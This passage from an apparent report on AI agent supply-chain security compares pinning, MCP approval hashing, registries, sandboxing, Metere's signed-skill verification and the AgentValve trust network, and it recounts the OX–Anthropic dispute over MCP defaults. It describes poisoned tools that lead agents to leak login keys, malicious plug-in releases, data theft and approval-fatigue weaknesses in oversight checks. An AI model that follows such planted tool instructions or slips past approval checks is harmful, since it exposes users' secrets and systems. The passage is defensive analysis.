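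### Pinning and fresh approval

Pinning protects users from later changes, even if an attacker takes over the whole project, but only if the software enforces it. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not check that the code they installed matched the pinned version. AIR, which sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected, told users to update their agents, because the agent itself has to make that check and no marketplace could fully fix the problem. GitHub had added pinning to Copilot's command-line version only that summer.

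Many users don't pin their plug-ins. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) describes unpinned installations, where reinstalling a plug-in fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment. AIR says its earlier research found 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, that could be hijacked through their repositories. Checking provenance would help little after such a takeover, because the malicious version would come from the usual repository.

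A simpler precaution is to wait a week before installing any new version. This would have avoided the malicious releases of LiteLLM, Nx and Cline, which were all available for less than a day. It would have narrowly failed with postmark-mcp, whose theft went unreported for about eight days. Waiting also delays security fixes, and if everyone waited, fewer people would be running new releases and noticing problems. Pinning delays fixes too, so a version that was safe when somebody reviewed it may have a known flaw a year later.

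For MCP tools, an application can store a hash of each description the user has approved and ask for approval again if the description changes. This doesn't detect code changes on a remote server if the description stays the same. Acharya and Gupta also warn that a provider could expand a tool's abilities in small steps, each too minor to worry the user. An approval screen should therefore compare the new version with both the first and the most recent version the user accepted.

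None of the three MCP security benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta examined fully tests for changes after approval, so there is little evidence of how well these defences work in practice.

### Curated registries

A registry that reviews its listings can save thousands of users from doing the same work. But a listing is weak evidence of a careful review. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the security company OX Security reports that nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried accepted a malicious test entry. Scanners often give conflicting results, so a registry that relies on them also needs people to investigate what they flag.

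Stricter review gives registry owners more power over who may publish, which tools appear first and whose appeals are heard. A company that runs a registry may also sell its own tools. A publisher rejected by the main registry for a popular agent could lose most of its potential users. Removing a malicious tool quickly requires much the same power, so users who want that protection have to trust someone to use the power fairly.

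Much of the burden of these defences falls on new publishers. OX wants marketplaces to require signed security information from developers with verified identities, which a company can supply more easily than a hobbyist or someone who needs to stay anonymous. AIR says marketplaces could also have reduced the risk from the pinning flaw by accepting plug-ins only from GitHub, but this would have shut out publishers on other hosts that the agents officially support.

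### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving a tool only the access it needs for its job. The designer's invoice assistant, for example, might be able to read one folder of invoices and send messages only to existing clients. Isolation enforces such limits by running the tool in a sandbox.

The other defences mostly try to lower p, the chance that a tool is malicious, or to estimate it better. Least privilege lowers L, the damage a malicious tool would do, so it helps even when the estimate of p is wrong. For example, Invariant Labs' poisoned addition tool could not have obtained private login keys if Cursor had been unable to open them. The same applies to suppliers such as LiteLLM, whose security scanner didn't need access to the publishing keys.

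Current agents often give plug-ins broad access without isolating them. Red Hat says that no part of a Claude Code plug-in runs in a sandbox and that every part inherits all of the user's permissions. A skill may start a script that contacts an MCP server, but the user consents only once, when installing the plug-in.

Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, applications that let people install a local server with one click must show the complete command that will run, warn that it could be dangerous and get the user's approval. The guidance recommends a sandbox but doesn't require one. Safety therefore depends mostly on the user's judgement, and few people can tell from a command whether the program it starts is safe.

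Isolation has drawbacks too. A sandboxed tool may fail because it can't reach a file it legitimately needs, and somebody then has to work out which permission to add. As with allowlists, limits are easier to set for an agent with one narrow job than for a general assistant.

### Skills as verifiable artifacts

Asking a person before every risky action is another way to limit harm, but people who see too many requests may stop reading them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that busy users end up approving everything. The paper does not measure this approval fatigue, but the earlier formula suggests why it might happen. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests will probably estimate p as close to zero, so reading the next one will hardly seem worth the effort.

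Metere proposes verifying skills before use so that fewer requests are needed. Each skill has a signed manifest, a file that lists its verification level and the kinds of action it needs to take. The company or person running the agent sets the level or authorises someone else to do so.

| Level | Evidence | When a person must consider an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Every time |
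| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of actions | When the action is not on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test among agents trying to cause damage | When the action is not on the list |
| Formal | A computer-checked proof shows that the skill keeps to its list | When the action is not on the list |

A file change can be undone if the software keeps the old version, but a sent email can't be. In Metere's scheme, every skill starts as unverified, even if a well-known company signed it, and the agent can't raise a skill's verification level while it is working. Any edit to a tested skill cancels the test result, so a thief who stole a publisher's key would gain less than in the LiteLLM attack, because the altered version would have to pass the test again. Metere acknowledges that the highest level is still an aspiration.

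A skill passes the test only if the changes made to a set of files match the changes that the agent's log records as approved and completed. If two files are missing but the log records only one deletion, something has bypassed the approval step. The log is wrong if it records a deletion that never happened.

The check compares the type of action and its target, but not the content, so an invoice saved in the right place with the wrong bank details would pass. Metere also says the check can't detect an agent that reads data and secretly sends it out, so it could miss a theft like the one by postmark-mcp.

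In 27,000 simulated runs, the check found all 21,600 planted faults and raised no false alarms in the other 5,400. This shows that the program works as intended. It is little evidence of how the program would handle real attacks, because Metere chose four kinds of fault that by definition make D and S differ.

In a second, more informative experiment, models from ten families produced 9,724 requests, about half of them meant as attacks. Metere's open-source software, Enclawed, blocked 76.3% of the attacks and no legitimate requests. Adding a program that monitors behaviour raised the figure to 80.2%, but also blocked 0.6% of legitimate requests. Metere says some of the missed "attacks" were refusals or garbled text, and reports that the software caught 100% of requests containing a recognisable fault. But the misses also included requests whose action and target looked harmless, and these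 could still have had harmful content, so 76% and 80% are a better guide than 100%.

The scheme assumes that nobody has stolen the operator's signing key or tampered with the stored log or the software that enforces the rules. It also requires someone to examine and test every new version of every skill. Neither experiment measured whether people read requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them.

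### AgentValve

Verifying a skill doesn't show whether an unfamiliar agent will deliver what it sells. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting how much money buyers can lose by trusting such an agent's reputation. The system, designed for agents that pay one another on a blockchain, replaces a single public score with a network of limited trust.

Each link in the network has a capacity, which is the amount one agent is prepared to risk on another. Suppose the designer's assistant has extended $10 of trust to a translation agent, which has extended $5 to a proofreading agent. The assistant can pay the proofreader up to $5 through that route. The seller gets the money immediately, but the capacity used for the payment is unavailable until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. After good feedback, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in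 the seller grows by the amount paid. Bad feedback removes the capacity permanently. If the buyer gives no feedback by the deadline, the capacity is restored but the buyer's direct trust in the seller doesn't grow.

This gives a limit on losses at any one time:

F ≤ C,

where F is the most that honest agents could lose and C is the total trust they have extended to dishonest ones. If two honest agents have each extended $10 to an attacker's agents, C is $20. The attacker can create thousands of identities that trust one another without limit, but all payments from honest agents still have to pass through those two links.

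The limit depends on a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, that supply the first links. Because AgentValve treats these identities as special from the start, Cheng and Friedman's proof about Sybil attacks does not apply to it. Whoever chooses the TrustRoots gains some of the power that a registry's owner would have. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the blockchain is secure and that honest buyers give feedback before the deadline.

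The test used a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Parts of the network were treated as dishonest, and up to 10,000 false identities were added to each. The possible loss stayed at C under the tested system, but under two simple scoring systems it grew in proportion to the number of false identities, reaching 10,000 times C. This result follows from the system's rules, since none of the false identities received any trust from honest agents. It doesn't show how large C would become in a real market.

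AgentValve's protection can also block ordinary payments. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 random pairs of agents from the Ethereum network and tried to send a payment worth no more than about $12 between each pair. Under the most generous limits in the main comparison, AgentValve allowed only half of the payments. The network had too little trust to carry 44% of them by any route, and limits on the number and length of routes blocked the remaining 6%. In a larger, denser artificial network, nearly all payments succeeded under the same limits. Random pairs are also a hard test, because 87% of the Ethereum transfers in the data were between agents that had dealt with each other before. Approving a common payment would cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

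Longer routes let more honest payments through, but they also let malicious buyers destroy more trust between honest agents by leaving false complaints. If a route can have at most H links, the trust these buyers destroy is at most H − 1 times what they have paid to honest agents. This limit rises from the amount they paid when routes can have two links to nine times that amount when routes can have ten.

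A new seller without existing trust can pay a TrustRoot a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of capacity, so a seller who wants to accept an initial order of $20 must pay $20. Like the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered, this fee excludes people who can't expect to earn it back, but it prevents a thief from profiting from the initial capacity alone.

Patient attackers could still use reputation seeding. If a seller completes $20 orders for 50 honest customers and all of them leave good feedback, the seller gains up to $1,000 of new trust to exploit. Fake customers would add no trust, so the attacker has to do real work. Thefts that buyers don't notice are harder to limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity becomes available again after the deadline, so the same seller could steal repeatedly without C falling.

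### Who is responsible for MCP's defaults?

Developers can add many of these protections themselves, but they disagree about which ones MCP should provide. In April 2026, OX Security publicised a dispute with Anthropic over MCP servers that run on the user's computer. An application starts such a server by running a command, and OX found products that let an outsider influence the command and take control of the computer.

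OX calls this "a critical, systemic vulnerability at the core" of MCP. It argues that developers inherit the risk from the official software kits. It told SecurityWeek that the current design "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". OX estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, but found only about 7,000 that were publicly accessible.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes their own security tool, Anthropic told OX in January, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only on-the-record comment was the word "expected", and that the fuller account of its position came from OX.

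Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the connection between it and the application can't protect either from the other. Anyone who wants to restrict a server has to isolate it themselves. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected, and flyingpenguin quotes a similar reply from Cursor, which said a user must accept any change to the relevant settings.

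OX proposed that the official kits run only predefined commands, block risky programs by default and make developers explicitly enable dangerous settings. It cited Flowise, a tool for building agents, which had filtered commands as vendors advise and was still vulnerable. But a filter in the official kits could have similar gaps, so the example also weakens the case for blocking risky programs. Running only predefined commands would protect better, because outsiders could no longer supply new ones, though it would make some legitimate uses harder.

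The maintainers are right that no connection standard can make a malicious program harmless once it is running. OX has the better argument about defaults, because many developers will never change them. OX listed ten serious flaws in products that use MCP and marked only three as patched, although SecurityWeek reported that more than ten had been fixed. A safer default in the official kits could protect new products whose developers have never heard of the dispute, but existing products would still have to adopt the update.
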